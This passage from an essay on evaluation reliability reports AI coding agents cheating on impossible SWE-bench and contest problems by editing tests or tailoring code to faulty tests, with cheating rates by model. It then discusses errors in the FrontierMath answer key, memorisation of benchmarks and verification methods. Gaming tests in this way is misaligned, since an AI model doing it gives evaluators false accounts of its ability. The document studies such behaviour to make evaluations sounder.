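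Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the contest problems than on the SWE-bench problems. On the conflicting version of the contest problems, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. On the SWE-bench problems, it cheated 66% of the time under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones.

Hiding the tests cut the passes on impossible SWE-bench problems to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents that wrote solutions flexible enough to handle unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable problems, because programmers normally use tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests. Read-only access was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could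 still tailor their code to particular tests.

Secrecy prevents this exploit, because an agent has to know what a faulty test checks for in order to pass it, but secrecy doesn't correct the test. Dishonest agents pass a faulty test that they can see, while honest ones fail. Hiding the test makes nearly every agent fail, and the evaluator may conclude that the problem is hard.

Hiding the tests also prevents agents from reporting errors in them, since an agent that can't see the tests can report only problems with the written task. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and ask for human help when they found a fault in a problem. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting problems fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. An evaluator could collect such reports into a list of suspect tests.

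### Forty-two per cent of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath, a mostly private maths benchmark, in November 2024. Each problem has an exact answer, often a large whole number, which a program compares with the stored one. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) called the problems "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematical work. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20.

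In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, the errors affected 19 of 50 problems.

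Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. So the old version had mainly rejected correct answers. This is the usual result of a mistake in an exact-answer key, because a wrong stored number rules out every correct submission and accepts only an answer that an honest solver would hardly ever produce. If all 147 errors had worked this way, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the old version, 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, may therefore have been much closer to the maximum than they looked.

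Such errors can help an evaluator detect leaks. If a system submits the same wrong 12-digit number that is in the key, the key has probably leaked, unless the system made the same mistake as the problem's author.

The gap between one problem in 20 and 42% also shows the limits of expert review. If the error rate was about the same in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. This comparison is rough because Epoch added problems later and may have counted errors differently. A larger random sample wouldn't have fixed this if the reviewers missed most of the errors in the problems they checked.

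### Who can check a secret key

Epoch audited FrontierMath itself, and outsiders can't confirm the 42% figure or check the corrections because only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. The errors in SWE-bench came to light because researchers in Shenzhen and Illinois, METR's maintainers and a LessWrong user could examine its problems and tests without the owner's help.

Models can memorise a benchmark if its problems and answers are all published. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem to find out what they had memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Keeping the answer key private would prevent this, but fewer people could then correct its errors.

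Hashing the answers makes errors even harder to find, because a question with a wrong hashed answer looks like a very difficult question that no system has solved. If several strong systems independently give the same answer and the hash rejects it, that is a warning sign, and someone should check the original answer. Their agreement doesn't prove there is an error, because similar systems often make similar mistakes.

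A commitment also locks in mistakes, like the 382 in the toy test. Outsiders can tell an honest correction from a dishonest switch only if they can see the question and the answer. If the evaluator commits to each answer separately, with its own random string, they can open one disputed answer, publish the correction with the reason for it and recalculate everyone's score while the other answers stay sealed.

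### Auditors, held-out questions and delayed publication

An evaluator can let outside auditors read the answer key without publishing it. The auditors can sign the published commitment after checking its contents, to show that the audited key is the one in use. The public then has to trust the auditors' competence and discretion, but not the evaluator's word that an audit took place. The auditors need time as well as access. SWE-bench Verified still contained at least 82 flawed problems after three engineers had reviewed each problem.

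The outsider best placed to find errors in FrontierMath's answer key was OpenAI, whose own models are scored on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. No other AI company had this access.

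Epoch AI withholds the remaining solutions so that it can check whether OpenAI's access inflates scores. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to be significant, so this check can miss a moderate advantage. It also isn't designed to find errors in the answer key, because the same people wrote the shared and withheld solutions.

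In the same test, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch's preliminary analysis, it seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. As in First Proof, keeping the answer secret couldn't prevent this.

Delayed publication lets everyone check the answer key eventually, as First Proof did by releasing its proofs, but people may already have acted on the scores by then. An evaluator can also use a published part of the key to estimate the error rate in a part that is still secret. Suppose an evaluator publishes a random half of a 300-question benchmark after a year. If outsiders find errors in 20% of that half, the error rate in the other half is probably within about 9 percentage points of 20%, assuming outsiders find nearly all the errors.

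Some tasks need human judges instead of a stored answer, which makes grading slow. Scientific American reported that First Proof's referees needed two days of intensive review at Harvard, and that some proofs fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold".

### Specifications that a computer can check

A formal specification replaces a list of tests with an exact statement of what every correct submission must satisfy. A computer can then check a proof that a program meets the specification for all inputs, not just the tested ones. The evaluator can publish the specification because it contains no answer to copy, and outsiders can then check it for mistakes.

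But writing a correct specification is harder than it seems, even for the sorting task. A specification that requires only an output in ascending order accepts a program that always returns an empty list. If the evaluator also requires every value in the input to appear in the output and vice versa, the program that removes repeated values still qualifies, because 1, 2 contains the same values as 2, 1, 2. The specification must also state that each value appears equally often in both lists, or someone can give a valid proof that a faulty program meets the specification.

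Mathematicians face the same difficulty with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 problems for which AI systems must supply Lean proofs. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problem statements into Lean, and Epoch had an AI translate the other 18. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the translated statement, but not that the translation matches the original problem. Epoch's reviewers had so far found no mistakes in the 18 translations, but they said that they weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain.
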